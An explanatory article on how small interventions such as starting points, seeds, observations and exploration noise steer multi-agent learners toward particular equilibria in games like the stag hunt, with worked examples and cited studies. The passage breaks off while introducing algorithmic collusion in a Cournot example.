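# How small interventions during training steer learners toward particular equilibria or conventions

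## Games with several equilibria, and how learners settle into one

Equilibrium selection is the question of which stable outcome a game reaches when it has more than one, and why. Economists and philosophers have studied it for decades, mostly with people in mind. A country's drivers could all keep left or all keep right, and once they do either, nobody has a reason to switch alone. The same question arises for computer programs that learn by playing one another. Two training runs with the same game, the same learning rule and almost the same starting point can reach different outcomes, with every learner in one run earning twice what its counterpart earns in the other. Any influence on the learning process that changes which outcome the learners reach counts as steering, intended or not, and sometimes a slightly different starting point is enough.

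### A stag hunt

The standard example comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters each decide, without conferring, whether to go after a stag, which takes both of them, or after hares, which either can catch alone. The game is symmetric, so one hunter's payoffs describe it:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 3 | 0 |
| Hunt hare | 2 | 1.5 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Both hunting stag is one, because whoever switches to hare drops from 3 to 2. Both hunting hare is another, because whoever switches to stag drops from 1.5 to 0. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, since either hunter would gain by copying the other. A hunter's best choice therefore depends on what they expect their partner to do, as Brian Skyrms points out at the start of his book *The Stag Hunt*.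 *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) restates the definition for machine learning as a point where one more improvement step by any single agent changes nothing. When several agents improve at once, there may be many such stopping points with different returns, whereas a single agent improving its policy against a fixed environment has only one.

Games in which players do best by matching one another in this way are coordination games. A convention is one of a coordination game's several equilibria, which players follow because others follow it. The best-known analysis of convention, given by the philosopher David Lewis in 1969, is stricter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis roughly requires that everyone conforms and expects the others to, that everyone has about the same preferences, and that once all but one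 conform, everyone wants the last one to conform too. People must also have been able to keep to a different pattern for the same reasons, and all of this must be common knowledge.

Hare hunting fails that test because a hare hunter would rather the partner hunted stag (for a payoff of 2 instead of 1.5). That leaves stag hunting without a qualifying alternative, so strictly it fails too. The philosopher Seumas Miller considers this a fault in the definition. The looser sense is the useful one for learning programs anyway, because an ordinary training loop doesn't create common knowledge.

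### The threshold at 0.6

If the partner hunts stag with probability p, hunting stag earns 3p on average, and hunting hare earns 2p + 1.5(1 − p), or 1.5 + 0.5p. The difference is 2.5p − 1.5, so hunting stag earns more only when p is above 0.6.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1988) proposed two ways of ranking equilibria, which give different results here. The payoff-dominant equilibrium, in this case stag, gives every player the highest payoff. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action earns the most on average against a partner who picks each action with equal probability. Against such a partner, stag earns 1.5 and hare earns 1.75, so hare is risk-dominant.

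At exactly 0.6 a hunter is indifferent, which gives the game one more Nash equilibrium: each hunts stag with probability 0.6 and earns 1.8. Learners rarely stay there. To see why, replace the two hunters with a large population that meets in random pairs, and let x be the share playing stag. The replicator equation, which goes back to Taylor and Jonker (1978), lets an action's share grow in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. For stag that excess comes to (1 − x)(2.5x − 1.5), so the share changes at the rate

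dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2.5x − 1.5).

The factor x(1 − x) only affects the speed. The last factor decides the direction, and it changes sign at 0.6.

If the population starts at x = 0.58, the last factor is −0.05 and the share hunting stag initially falls by only about 0.012 per unit of time. But each hunter who leaves lowers the expected payoff from hunting stag for the rest, so more of them leave, and after about 7.5 units fewer than 1% still hunt stag. If the population starts at x = 0.62 instead, with just four more stag hunters in every hundred, the same feedback raises the share, slowly at first and then faster, until it passes 99% after about 8.3 units.

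An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a learning process ends at that equilibrium. In this game, hare's basin is all starting points below 0.6, and stag's is all those above. The boundary between them is called the tipping point, a term also used for the size of the intervention needed to cross it. Stag is the better outcome but has the smaller basin, covering 0.4 of the line compared with 0.6 for hare.

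The width of the basin also partly predicts how people play. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 subjects and then ran new ones. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance reliably predicted what subjects did. Subjects chose stag more often as its basin grew, but the results varied widely. Among earlier treatments with a stag basin between 0.1 and 0.5, the stag rate in the eighth round ranged from 0% to 90%.

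One of the new games is close to the running example, with a stag basin of 0.385. When subjects played it as one of sixteen games on the same screen, stag choices fell from 47% in the first round to 20% in the fifteenth. When other subjects played it on its own, with the same payoffs, stag choices rose to high levels with experience. In another of the sixteen games, one group of subjects rose above 90% stag while a different group fell below 20%. The basin therefore predicts the likelihood of settling on stag reasonably well, but predicts the behavior of any particular group poorly.

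### Paths that do not reverse

Suppose every stag hunt earns a bonus b, whether or not it succeeds. Hare-hare remains an equilibrium while b is below 1.5, because a hunter who switches to stag alone earns only b. Stag-stag remains an equilibrium while b is above −1, where a negative b is a fee on stag hunting.

If b rises past 1.5 in a population of hare hunters that always includes a few stag hunters, everyone moves to stag. When b returns to zero, they stay, because each earns 3 and would earn 2 by switching to hare. Moving them back takes a fee above 1 on hunting stag. When b is between −1 and 1.5, the population could be in either state, depending on b's past values. This dependence on a parameter's path is called hysteresis, and it means that restoring the parameter's old value does not restore the old outcome. Lock-in is the related fact that the equilibrium persists after the influence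 that selected it has ended, though how long it persists among real learners is a separate question.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, found that equilibria merge or disappear as learners change how much they experiment. As with bonuses, where the learners end up depends on the history of the exploration rate, not just its final value.

### How three kinds of learner update

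Most learners in this field are independent learners, which means that each adjusts to its own actions and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. The replicator equation describes some of them quite well. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of learners that make an action more likely in proportion to the reward it has just brought. If their steps are very small, these learners follow the equation over any fixed stretch of time.

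Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value. After each round, the learner moves the estimate for the action it played a fraction of the way toward the reward it received. If the fraction is 0.1, a stag estimate of 1.8 falls to 1.62 after a failed hunt and rises to 1.92 after a successful one. (In games with changing states, the learner also adds the discounted value of the next state to the reward before updating.) The learner mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. Against a partner who hunts stag with a steady probability p, the stag estimate drifts toward 3p and the hare estimate toward 1.5 + 0.5p, so the learner comes to prefer stag when p is above 0.6 and hare when it is below. For a smoothed version of the rule, Leonardos and Piliouras write the dynamics as the replicator term plus an exploration term that pulls toward an even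 mix of actions.

A policy-gradient learner skips the estimates and adjusts its policy directly. It works out which direction of change in the policy's parameters would raise its expected reward, then takes a small step that way. If a single parameter sets the probability x of hunting stag through a logistic curve, and the partner hunts stag with probability y, the step is proportional to x(1 − x)(2.5y − 1.5). With two separate learners, the starting point is a pair of probabilities, so the basins are regions of a square and the tipping point becomes a curve. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) mapped such a square for a stag hunt by starting ordinary policy gradient from a grid of 441 points, and only 27% of the starts ended in cooperation.

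A learner's regret is the gap between what the best single action would have earned over all past rounds and what the learner actually earned. A no-regret learner's average regret shrinks to zero. One common no-regret method, multiplicative weights, gives each action a weight and, after every round, multiplies it by an exponential of the payoff that action would have earned. In the stag hunt, a round against a stag-hunting partner adds 1 unit to the log-odds of playing stag, and a round against a hare-hunting partner subtracts 1.5, so the changes balance when the partner hunts stag in 60% of rounds. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Φ-Regret Minimization in Games* (2021) notes that the replicator equation is the continuous-time version of this method. The no-regret guarantee doesn't determine which equilibrium learners reach, because two learners have no regret whether they both always hunt stag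 or both always hunt hare.

All three rules have the same threshold of 0.6 when both learners start at the same probability, but their basins differ when the learners start at different probabilities. If one hunter starts with a 0.40 probability of choosing stag and the other with 0.77, then in the limit of small steps the replicator equation takes the pair to hare and the policy gradient above takes it to stag. The policy-gradient rule changes probabilities more slowly near 0 and 1, so the second hunter's probability of stag falls slowly enough for the first hunter's to rise past 0.6. The basins therefore depend on the learning rule as well as the game, and whoever picks the rule has some influence over the outcome.

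A learner's attitude to risk can matter just as much. In a multi-step stag hunt in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), strongly risk-averse learners settled on the risk-dominant outcome, with team returns near 20, while less risk-averse ones reached the payoff-dominant outcome, with returns near 60. Risk attitude seems to matter less for people. When Dal Bó and colleagues paid subjects through a lottery scheme meant to make them risk-neutral, the subjects' play hardly changed.

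### Changed weights and changed context

The three rules above all change numbers stored inside the learner, but agents built on large language models can also adapt without such changes. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) treat an agent's behaviour as a function of its weights, which are the parameters set by training, and its context, which is the text it has in front of it. Experience can change either one. Changes to the context take effect on the next task, but old and new experience have to share limited space. Weight updates persist without using space in the context, but they take more computation, and an update that helps on one task can hurt performance on another.

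On 109 tasks in four environments, keeping past attempts in context raised agents' mean success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding reinforcement learning on the weights brought it to 51.6%. The agents worked alone, so these results measure the effect of context but aren't evidence about conventions.

Groups can adapt this way too. In *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, a failed delivery can lower a trading partner's recorded reliability and shift later plans toward other partners, while the underlying model stays fixed. The teams in *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) improve at unfamiliar cooperative tasks by looking up past episodes. For steering, the difference is mostly in how long a nudge lasts. One of the memory policies that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested discards the oldest episodes to make room for new ones. Under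 such a policy, an early nudge eventually drops out of the record, but its effect can still last if the group has meanwhile filled its memory with rounds of the new convention.

### What "small" means, and three different effects

An intervention can be small in its size at any moment, in its duration, in its total cost, or in the share of agents it touches, and one that is small in one respect may be large in another. The population at x = 0.58 starts just below the tipping point of 0.6. A bonus b on stag hunting lowers the tipping point to 0.6 − 0.4b. A bonus of 0.04 lowers it only to 0.584, so the population still moves to hare however long the bonus lasts. A bonus of 0.1 lowers it to 0.56. The share of stag hunters then rises and passes 0.6 after a little over one unit of time, when the bonus can stop, at a total cost of roughly 0.07 per hunter. Converting three hunters in every hundred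 to stag would also work, with no bonus at all. If the population had started at 0.30, more than thirty in every hundred would have had to be converted. How small an intervention can be and still work depends a good deal on how close the learners already are to the tipping point.

The brief bonus of 0.1 steers learners toward one of two existing equilibria, since stag-stag and hare-hare are both available before and after it. Less obvious settings can also affect which equilibrium learners reach. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains in the short run by betraying the other. Their learners could settle either on permanent betrayal or on cooperation that lasts until someone betrays. When the learners revised their policies more gradually, both equilibria remained, but the basin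 for cooperation grew under some payoffs and the basin for betrayal grew under others.

Other influences change the set of equilibria. In the stag hunt, a permanent bonus above 1.5 removes hare-hare as an equilibrium. In the repeated game of Martucci and colleagues, the exploration rate and the weight learners put on future rewards determine whether betrayal, cooperation or both can be stable. Shcherbinin and colleagues add a correction to policy gradient that accounts for how the other agent will learn, and its effect depends on whether it is permanent. If the correction stays on, it shifts the point where learners settle, which then need not be an equilibrium of the original game. If it fades out once the learners are inside the right basin, it only selects among the original equilibria.

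The remaining possibility is that behaviour changes only while the influence lasts. A bonus of 0.1 for half a unit of time raises the share playing stag from 0.58 to about 0.587. That is still below 0.6, so when the bonus ends the population goes back to hunting hare. During the bonus this case looks just like the successful one, so the only way to tell them apart is to withdraw the influence and let the learners carry on.

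## Starting points, random seeds and a few examples of the wanted convention

The briefest intervention is to choose where the learners start, or influence their first few rounds, and then leave them alone. This can work because early choices become part of the history that the partner responds to. In one version of the stag hunt, two hunters each keep a record of what the other has done and choose the better reply to that record, a rule that economists call fictitious play. Stag is the better reply when the partner has hunted stag in more than 60% of past rounds. If each hunter has seen the other hunt stag in four of the first six rounds (67%), both hunt stag in round seven, the share of stag hunts in each record rises to five out of seven, and it keeps rising. If each has seen only three stag hunts (50%), both go after hares, and the share falls.

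So one choice per hunter separates the two histories, and the difference soon becomes expensive to undo. Right after round six, two rounds of stag hunting by both would lift the poorer records back above 60%. After ten more rounds of hares the records stand at three out of sixteen, and it would take seventeen stag rounds in a row. (Economists describe technologies that gain from every new adopter in similar terms, as having increasing returns.)

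### The continental divide

Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, tested whether people split where fictitious play predicts. Subjects played in groups of seven for fifteen rounds. In each round everyone privately picked a number from 1 to 14, and their earnings depended on their own number and the group's median, the middle one of the seven. Subjects could see the full payoff table. After each round they learned the median, but not who had chosen what.

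The payoffs reward staying fairly close to the median, but the best reply is usually a step away from it:

| Group's median | Best reply | Payoff for that reply (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 60 |
| 4 | 3 | 66 |
| 5 | 4 | 71 |
| 7 | 5 | 83 |
| 8 | 10 | 89 |
| 10 | 11 | 100 |
| 11 | 12 | 106 |
| 12 | 12 | 112 |

Everyone choosing 3 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 12. If a group starts at 7 and every member makes the best reply to the last median, the group moves to 5, then 4, then 3. Each move is the best available at the time, but the payoff for making it falls from 83 cents to 60. A group that starts at 8 moves to 10, 11 and then 12, and its members earn more at every step.

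Of the ten groups that played, five happened to open with a median of 7 or below, and all five ended at 3. The other five opened at 8 or above and ended at 12, where each subject earned $1.12 a round, compared with $0.60 at 3. One person's first choice can decide where a group ends up. A group that opens with 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 10 has a median of 7, but if either person who chose 7 had chosen 8, the median would have been 8.

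In his lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*, Crawford (2013) argues that the results are described well by a very simple learning rule, in which people move toward whatever choice would have earned more against the latest median. He thinks subjects in groups of seven treated their own influence on the median as negligible, so nobody was trying to lead the others upward. But predicting where a group will end up also requires knowing how people make their first choice, before they have anything to learn from.

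The result held in all ten groups, but the experimenters didn't assign the opening medians. The groups that opened high may have contained more ambitious people, who would have moved up from any starting point. That seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since the groups divided just where the payoff table puts the boundary. A cleaner test would take the same learners and change only their starting point.

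### Left-driving runs and right-driving runs

In self-play, the learners in a training run practise only with one another. Each run has a random seed, a number that fixes the initial network weights and the later random draws, so researchers can easily get a new run by changing the seed.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, ran a traffic game twenty times. In the game, ten agents drive around a grid, each seeing only the direction of its goal and any agents nearby. An agent gains 1 point for reaching its goal, loses 5 for hitting another agent, and loses 0.1 for hitting a wall. After 800,000 episodes, the agents kept to the left in some runs and to the right in others. Either convention works well among agents that share it, but when the researchers moved one agent into a group that drove on the other side, its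 reward dropped sharply.

Pairing agents from separate runs in this way is called cross-play, and it has become the usual test for incompatible conventions. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) use it in *ConventionPlay* to discover unlabelled conventions. They fill a matrix with the return that policy i earns when paired with policy j, then group policies whose rows are similar. The groups can differ greatly in size because self-play finds some conventions more easily than others. A new agent that trains with partners drawn from such a population mostly meets the common conventions, so Sriraman and colleagues first draw a convention, each with equal probability, and then a partner that follows it.

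### Adding a few observations to self-play

Suppose an agent has to join a group that already drives on the left. Self-play might teach it to drive on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy, observationally augmented self-play, uses a small sample of what the existing group does. Each observation is a state s together with the action a that a group member took in it. If D_i is the set of observations for player i, that player's policy π_i is trained to increase

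J_i(π_i, π_−i) + λ Σ log π_i(a | s), summed over the pairs (s, a) in D_i.

J_i is the expected reward from the game, given the other players' policies π_−i. The sum rises as the policy gives more probability to the observed actions, and λ sets the weight of this sum (it was 1 in the experiments). The agent learns to drive from the reward, but the reward doesn't determine which side of the road to drive on. The agent learns that from the observations, which are far too few to teach it to drive.

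Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove, for a simpler kind of learner, that observations can enlarge the wanted convention's basin of attraction. In this setting, two players take turns switching to their best reply. Before they begin, the experimenter overwrites their starting policies with the observed actions, in the observed states only, and does not use the data again. The proof assumes strategic complements, meaning that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other's best reply does too. Under this assumption, any starting point that already led to the wanted convention still does after the overwriting.

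Some starting points that led elsewhere now also lead to the wanted convention. If we change a policy outside the basin into that convention one state at a time, one of the changes must move it into the basin, because the convention itself is inside. For the policy just before that change, a single observation is enough if it happens to be of the right state.

A follow-up, *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), makes the stronger claim that starting from a model trained on such data can only improve the chance of learning the wanted convention. This claim is broader than the proof, which covers games with strategic complements and players who switch immediately to a best reply.

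A neural network has no separate entry for each state that an experimenter could overwrite, so in the main experiments the data stay in the objective throughout training, with weight λ. Keeping them there can create equilibria that the original game lacks. Suppose five agents each earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice, A or B. If one of them must always choose A, it becomes stable for the other four to choose B. Letting λ fade to zero removes this risk. Some forms of reward shaping also avoid it, because they are equivalent to a different starting point. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept λ constant, and their agents still learned policies that fitted the group's convention.

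In the traffic game, two observations per agent, twenty in all, were enough to get the newcomer to drive on the group's side of the road. An agent that only imitated the same twenty observations drove badly.

In the communication task, a speaker is given the goal, which is one of three landmarks, and a listener has to go there. The speaker can send any of 20 symbols, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. Pairs trained together did well, but a speaker and a listener from different pairs couldn't communicate. Imitation alone was enough to train a compatible speaker, which only has to learn a symbol for each landmark. Even with hundreds of observations, imitation alone failed badly for the listener, which also has to learn to move around. Adding self-play gave high rewards with relatively few observations.

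The third task is a stag hunt on an 8-by-8 grid. An agent earns 1 for stepping on a plant. Both earn 5 if they step on the stag at the same moment, but an agent that arrives alone gets nothing. Joint hunting is worth more than gathering plants but is harder to find, and ordinary self-play didn't reach it in any run. To get hunters to observe, the researchers had to train some agents with altered payoffs of 0 for plants and 0.1 for reaching the stag alone.

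With moderate amounts of data from those hunters, new agents in the unaltered game often learned to hunt. They then earned nearly as much as two hunters trained together, and more than pairs trained together without the data. Lerer and Peysakhovich report average rewards for each amount of data, not the share of runs that reached each convention, so their results don't show exactly how often agents learned to hunt. They tried up to 2,048 observations per agent, so agents probably needed more data here than in traffic, where the wanted convention was one that self-play found anyway.

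### Learners with different favourites

In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied learners that benefit from sharing a convention but prefer different ones. Twenty-four independent learners, each with its own neural network, move around a field of 685 berry plants in up to five colours. A berry is worth 2 to an agent if it has that agent's favourite colour and 1 otherwise. Agents can replant unripe berries in another colour, and berries ripen faster when more of the field shares their colour. Everyone would therefore eat more if the whole field were one colour, but agents with different favourites disagree on which colour it should be.

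When the field started all yellow, four equal groups of agents with different favourite colours learned not to replant it, and they harvested as much as it could produce. The field stayed largely yellow even when all 24 agents preferred red. When it started with five colours in equal shares, the same four groups kept replanting over one another and ate little. Agents who all had the same favourite did better from the mixed start, but they stopped improving the field once about 58% of the berries were a single colour. Beyond that point, each agent was better off eating and leaving the planting to others.

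The learning rule is the same in all these cases, so the difference comes from the starting field. Unlike the opening median in the continental divide, the field resets at the beginning of every episode, so the agents in the yellow condition get the same push throughout training. The comparison shows how strongly a game's initial state can favour a convention, but it is weaker evidence that one early difference would last.

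In longer runs that started from the mixed field, Köster and colleagues used groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4. Each group first planted its own favourite colour. The blue group, and later the yellow group, then learned to plant red, the favourite of the largest group, although that group made up less than half of the population. Other seeds gave similar results, so the mix of preferences seems to have mattered more here than the random seed.

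When the four groups were equal in size, there was no largest group to follow, and the brightness of the berries decided which colour won. Köster and colleagues gave one colour a total brightness of 450 and the others 200, and the bright colour spread. Brightness doesn't affect the payoffs, but the network's vision component adds up its inputs, so brighter berries produce a stronger signal. Someone choosing colours for a simulated world could easily steer its agents this way without meaning to.

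### Separating the seed from the algorithm

Comparing seeds is an imprecise way to study starting points, because a difference between two runs could come from the initial weights or from later random draws. Shcherbinin and colleagues mapped a 441-point grid of starting policies for the stag hunt. This is a more precise test because only the starting policies vary, but nobody can map a large network's starting points that way.

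The game and the algorithm determine how likely each convention is, and the seed determines which one a particular run reaches. Different seeds can therefore reach the same convention simply because it is likely. *PopGen* (2026) includes a task in which two agents must meet at one of four landmarks. In five batches of self-play with four seeds each, only one batch covered all four landmarks. In another, all four seeds settled on the western one.

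Much of this apparently strong bias could be luck. If every seed were equally likely to pick each landmark, only about 9% of batches would cover all four, and the chance that at least one of five batches agreed completely would be roughly 8%. The same work gives a more convincing example from Overcooked, a game in which two agents make soup together. Self-play pairs mostly put onions in the pot and rarely fetched a dish or scooped the soup. When nearly all seeds lean the same way like this, the cause is more likely to be the game and the learning rule than the starting point.

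Changing the learning rule can make a large difference. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) used Overcooked to compare MAPPO, a standard policy-gradient method for teams, with Disco103, an update rule found by machine search. Agents trained with MAPPO scored 18.5 with their training partners and 3.0 with ten unfamiliar ones, while those trained with Disco103 scored 2.8 and 10.0. The low score with training partners weakens the case for Disco103, because its agents may have stayed flexible partly by never settling on an effective convention. Both kinds of agent also did worse with unfamiliar partners after training than at the start, by 9.8 points for MAPPO and 3.4 for Disco103.

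Smaller changes to the code may matter less, at least for algorithms designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) studied Other-Play, which trains agents not to rely on choices that the game's symmetries leave arbitrary, such as left or right in an empty grid. They trained 176 policies, using eight seeds for each of 22 versions of the code, which differed in details such as the initial weights, the learning rate schedule and the number of network layers. They excluded half of the versions for playing too poorly. Among the rest, agents from different seeds of the same version scored 4.89 together, and agents from different versions scored 4.85. Changing the version therefore caused practically no more miscoordination than changing the seed alone. The test covered only one game, though, and ordinary self-play might well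 be more sensitive.

Separately trained agents don't always have trouble coordinating. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), agents trained from five random seeds drove about as well with one another as with partners from their own run, in both success rate and realism. A real city's road layout may leave fewer choices to convention than a bare grid does.

The clearest separation of start from algorithm comes from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. Entropy regularization is a term in training that pushes a policy to stay random. Forkel and colleagues prove that in any fully cooperative game there is a strength above which exact policy-gradient learning reaches the same policy from every starting point. (The proof is for policies with a separate entry for each situation,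 not for neural networks.) Their small example has three actions:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Play 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Play 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary learners can settle on both playing 1 or both playing 2, but when learners who settled on different actions meet, both lose 2. Against a partner who picks at random, actions 1 and 2 each earn only 1/3 on average, while action 3 always earns 1. Strong enough regularization keeps partners random enough that all learners come to prefer action 3. In this game, that happens once the regularization coefficient passes a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, and the random seed then no longer affects which action they prefer.

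Forkel and colleagues found that neural network agents trained from different seeds coordinated almost perfectly in the card game Hanabi with an entropy coefficient of 0.05. But learning the same policy from every seed doesn't guarantee that the policy is good. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a coefficient high enough to achieve this resulted in a very poor policy.

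## Exploration noise as a selector of equilibria

A learner that always played the action that looked best would never find out that another had become better, so most learning rules include some random exploration. Forkel and colleagues showed that a strong enough push toward randomness can bring every training run to the same policy. Much weaker noise can also determine which equilibrium learners reach if it never stops, and so can a temporary burst of noise. In the stag hunt, both usually lead learners to hunt hare, but for different reasons. A designer who controls when learners explore can reverse the effect of persistent noise.

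### Counting mistakes

In a population of 20 hunters, each plays against the other 19. Every so often, a hunter revises its strategy, choosing the best reply to what the others are doing. Stag is the best reply when more than 60% of the others, or at least 12 of the 19, hunt stag. Without noise, a population in which everyone hunts stag stays that way permanently, as does one in which everyone hunts hares.

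Now suppose that in every round each hunter independently picks the wrong action with a small probability ε. Economists call these errors mistakes or mutations. If everyone hunts hares, 12 hunters must make a mistake in the same round before any of the others has a reason to switch. If everyone hunts stag, 8 mistakes can be enough to give the others a reason to switch, because each of the remaining 12 stag hunters then sees only 11 others hunting stag.

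There are 125,970 ways to choose which 12 of the 20 hunters slip, and the same number of ways to choose 8. The chance of moving from hare to stag in a given round is therefore about 125,970 × ε¹², and the chance of moving back is about 125,970 × ε⁸. The first chance is ε⁴ times the second, or one 10,000th of it when ε is 0.1 and one 100-millionth when ε is 0.01. Over a long enough run, the population spends nearly all its time hunting hares, and that share approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if it keeps a positive share of the time as the chance of a mistake approaches zero.

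This way of selecting equilibria goes back to *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and a paper by Peyton Young in the same journal issue. Both studied recurring mistakes rather than a single shock. In a symmetric coordination game with two actions, these mistakes select the risk-dominant equilibrium, because it has the larger basin of attraction and so takes more mistakes to leave. Garrido-Merchán lists the tendency of noisy independent learners to reach the risk-dominant outcome among the places where the correspondence between game theory and reinforcement learning fails.

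The starting point does not affect this long-run prediction, but it can still affect behavior for as long as anyone observes the group. With ε at 0.01, eight or more of the twenty hunters slip in the same round only about once in 90 billion rounds.

### Where the mistakes happen

The count assumes that hunters make mistakes equally often in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, asked what happens without that assumption. If mistakes are experiments, it is odd for people who already get the game's highest payoff to experiment as often as people stuck at a worse equilibrium. In their example, each player gets 8 at the better equilibrium and 6 at the worse one. The tipping point is 0.6, as in the running stag hunt, so the argument carries over directly.

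Hunters might make mistakes with probability ε when hare is the prevailing best reply, and with the smaller probability εᵃ, where a > 1, when stag is. Leaving hare still takes 12 mistakes, with a chance proportional to ε¹². Leaving stag takes 8 of the rarer mistakes, with a chance proportional to ε⁸ᵃ. Stag is harder to leave when a is above 1.5, because 8a then exceeds 12. With ε at 0.01 and a at 2, stag hunters make a mistake once in 10,000 rounds, and leaving stag is 100 million times less likely than leaving hare. Bergin and Lipman find the same threshold for large populations.

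Their general theorem shows that, for any learning process with finitely many states, small mistake rates that differ from state to state can bring the noisy process as close as desired to any long-run outcome it could have without mistakes. That outcome may be a strict equilibrium (one where each player's action is the only best reply) or a mixture of several. The prediction of hare therefore comes from the assumption about how mistake rates compare across states, not from noise alone, and that assumption needs a separate defense.

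The theorem requires some exploration rates to shrink faster than others. If stag hunters always explore a tenth as often as hare hunters, hare is still selected as both rates approach zero. But this limit can be a poor guide to learners that explore at a fixed rate. In the population of 20, the tenfold difference makes stag last longer than hare whenever ε is above about 0.01. At an ε of 0.05, stag lasts hundreds of times longer.

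Bergin and Lipman argued that economists needed a model of why mistakes happen, rather than arguing for particular mistake rates. Van Damme and Weibull (2002) supplied such a model in *Evolution in Games with Endogenous Mistake Probabilities*. In it, players can avoid mistakes by taking more care, but care takes effort, so they are more careful when a slip would lose them more. A stag hunter loses 1 from a lone slip and a hare hunter loses 1.5, so hare hunters are more careful, which restores the prediction of hare. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) argues that this result comes from players attending to payoff losses when they choose their mistake rates, not from the effort that care takes.

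The equilibrium that learning programs reach therefore depends largely on whether their exploration varies with what they are earning or with what they would lose by switching actions. Softmax exploration, which weights each action by the exponential of its estimated value, varies with the loss. At a temperature of 0.25, a softmax learner whose partner always hunts stag tries hare 1.8% of the time, while one whose partner always hunts hares tries stag about 0.25% of the time. The simplest rule, which picks a random action at a fixed rate, depends on neither earnings nor losses. A rule that explores less when earnings are high would favour stag.

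### Exploring less as payoffs rise

Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, built a rule of that kind. Each player holds a belief about the probabilities with which the others choose their actions. It plays a slightly randomised best reply to that belief for a long block of rounds, called an epoch. At the end of the epoch the player may run a statistical test of the belief against what the others did. If the belief fails, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player usually keeps it, but with probability

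ξ^f(u)

it explores by drawing a new belief anyway. Here ξ is a small number between 0 and 1, u is the payoff the player expects, and f is an increasing function that the designer chooses. Because ξ is below 1, a higher payoff means less exploration.

Suppose two hunters use f(u) = u and ξ = 0.01. When both hunt stag, each explores with a probability of about 0.01³, or one in a million, per test. When both hunt hares, the probability is 0.01^1.5, or one in a thousand. A single exploration can break up either pair. The new belief changes what the explorer does, so the partner's belief fails its next test, and both players may keep drawing new beliefs until belief and behaviour match again, which could happen at either equilibrium.

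The comparison therefore depends on how soon some player explores, not on the size of the basins. The player with the lowest f(u) is the most likely to explore. Yang and Wu prove that as ξ approaches zero, the players spend almost all their epochs at approximate Nash equilibria that make the lowest f(u) as high as possible. In the stag hunt, this is the stag equilibrium, where the lowest payoff is 3, compared with 1.5 at the other equilibrium.

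In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) extend the result to games with changing states, where players care about discounted future payoffs and may see only noisy signals of each other's actions. They replace u with the player's total discounted value.

The function f need not be the same for everyone, which gives a designer a way to favour one player without touching the payoffs. Take two players who want to match but prefer different matches, a game known as the battle of the sexes. Ana prefers A and Bo prefers B. Each cell gives Ana's payoff first:

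| | Bo plays A | Bo plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana plays A | 1.5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If both use f(u) = u, the lowest value is 1 whether both play A or both play B, so the two outcomes tie. If Ana uses u/4, she explores more at any given payoff. The lowest value is then 0.375 when both play A and 0.25 when both play B, so the process selects A, her favourite. Bo could restore the tie by dividing his payoffs by 4 as well.

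These theorems assume that players know enough about the game to compute best replies, that their epochs are coordinated, and that testing errors are much rarer than exploration. For the two hunters with ξ at 0.01, Yang and Wu's condition requires the test to go wrong less than once in a trillion epochs. The selection is exact only in the limit, as exploration and testing errors disappear.

### Collusion as the selected equilibrium

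Wang and Wu apply their result to firms in Cournot competition, where each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In a small example, two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. If each produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. This is the competitive (Cournot–Nash) outcome, because neither could earn more by changing its own output. If each produces 3, the price is 6 and each earns 18, but a firm that alone raises its output to 4 earns 20 for that round.

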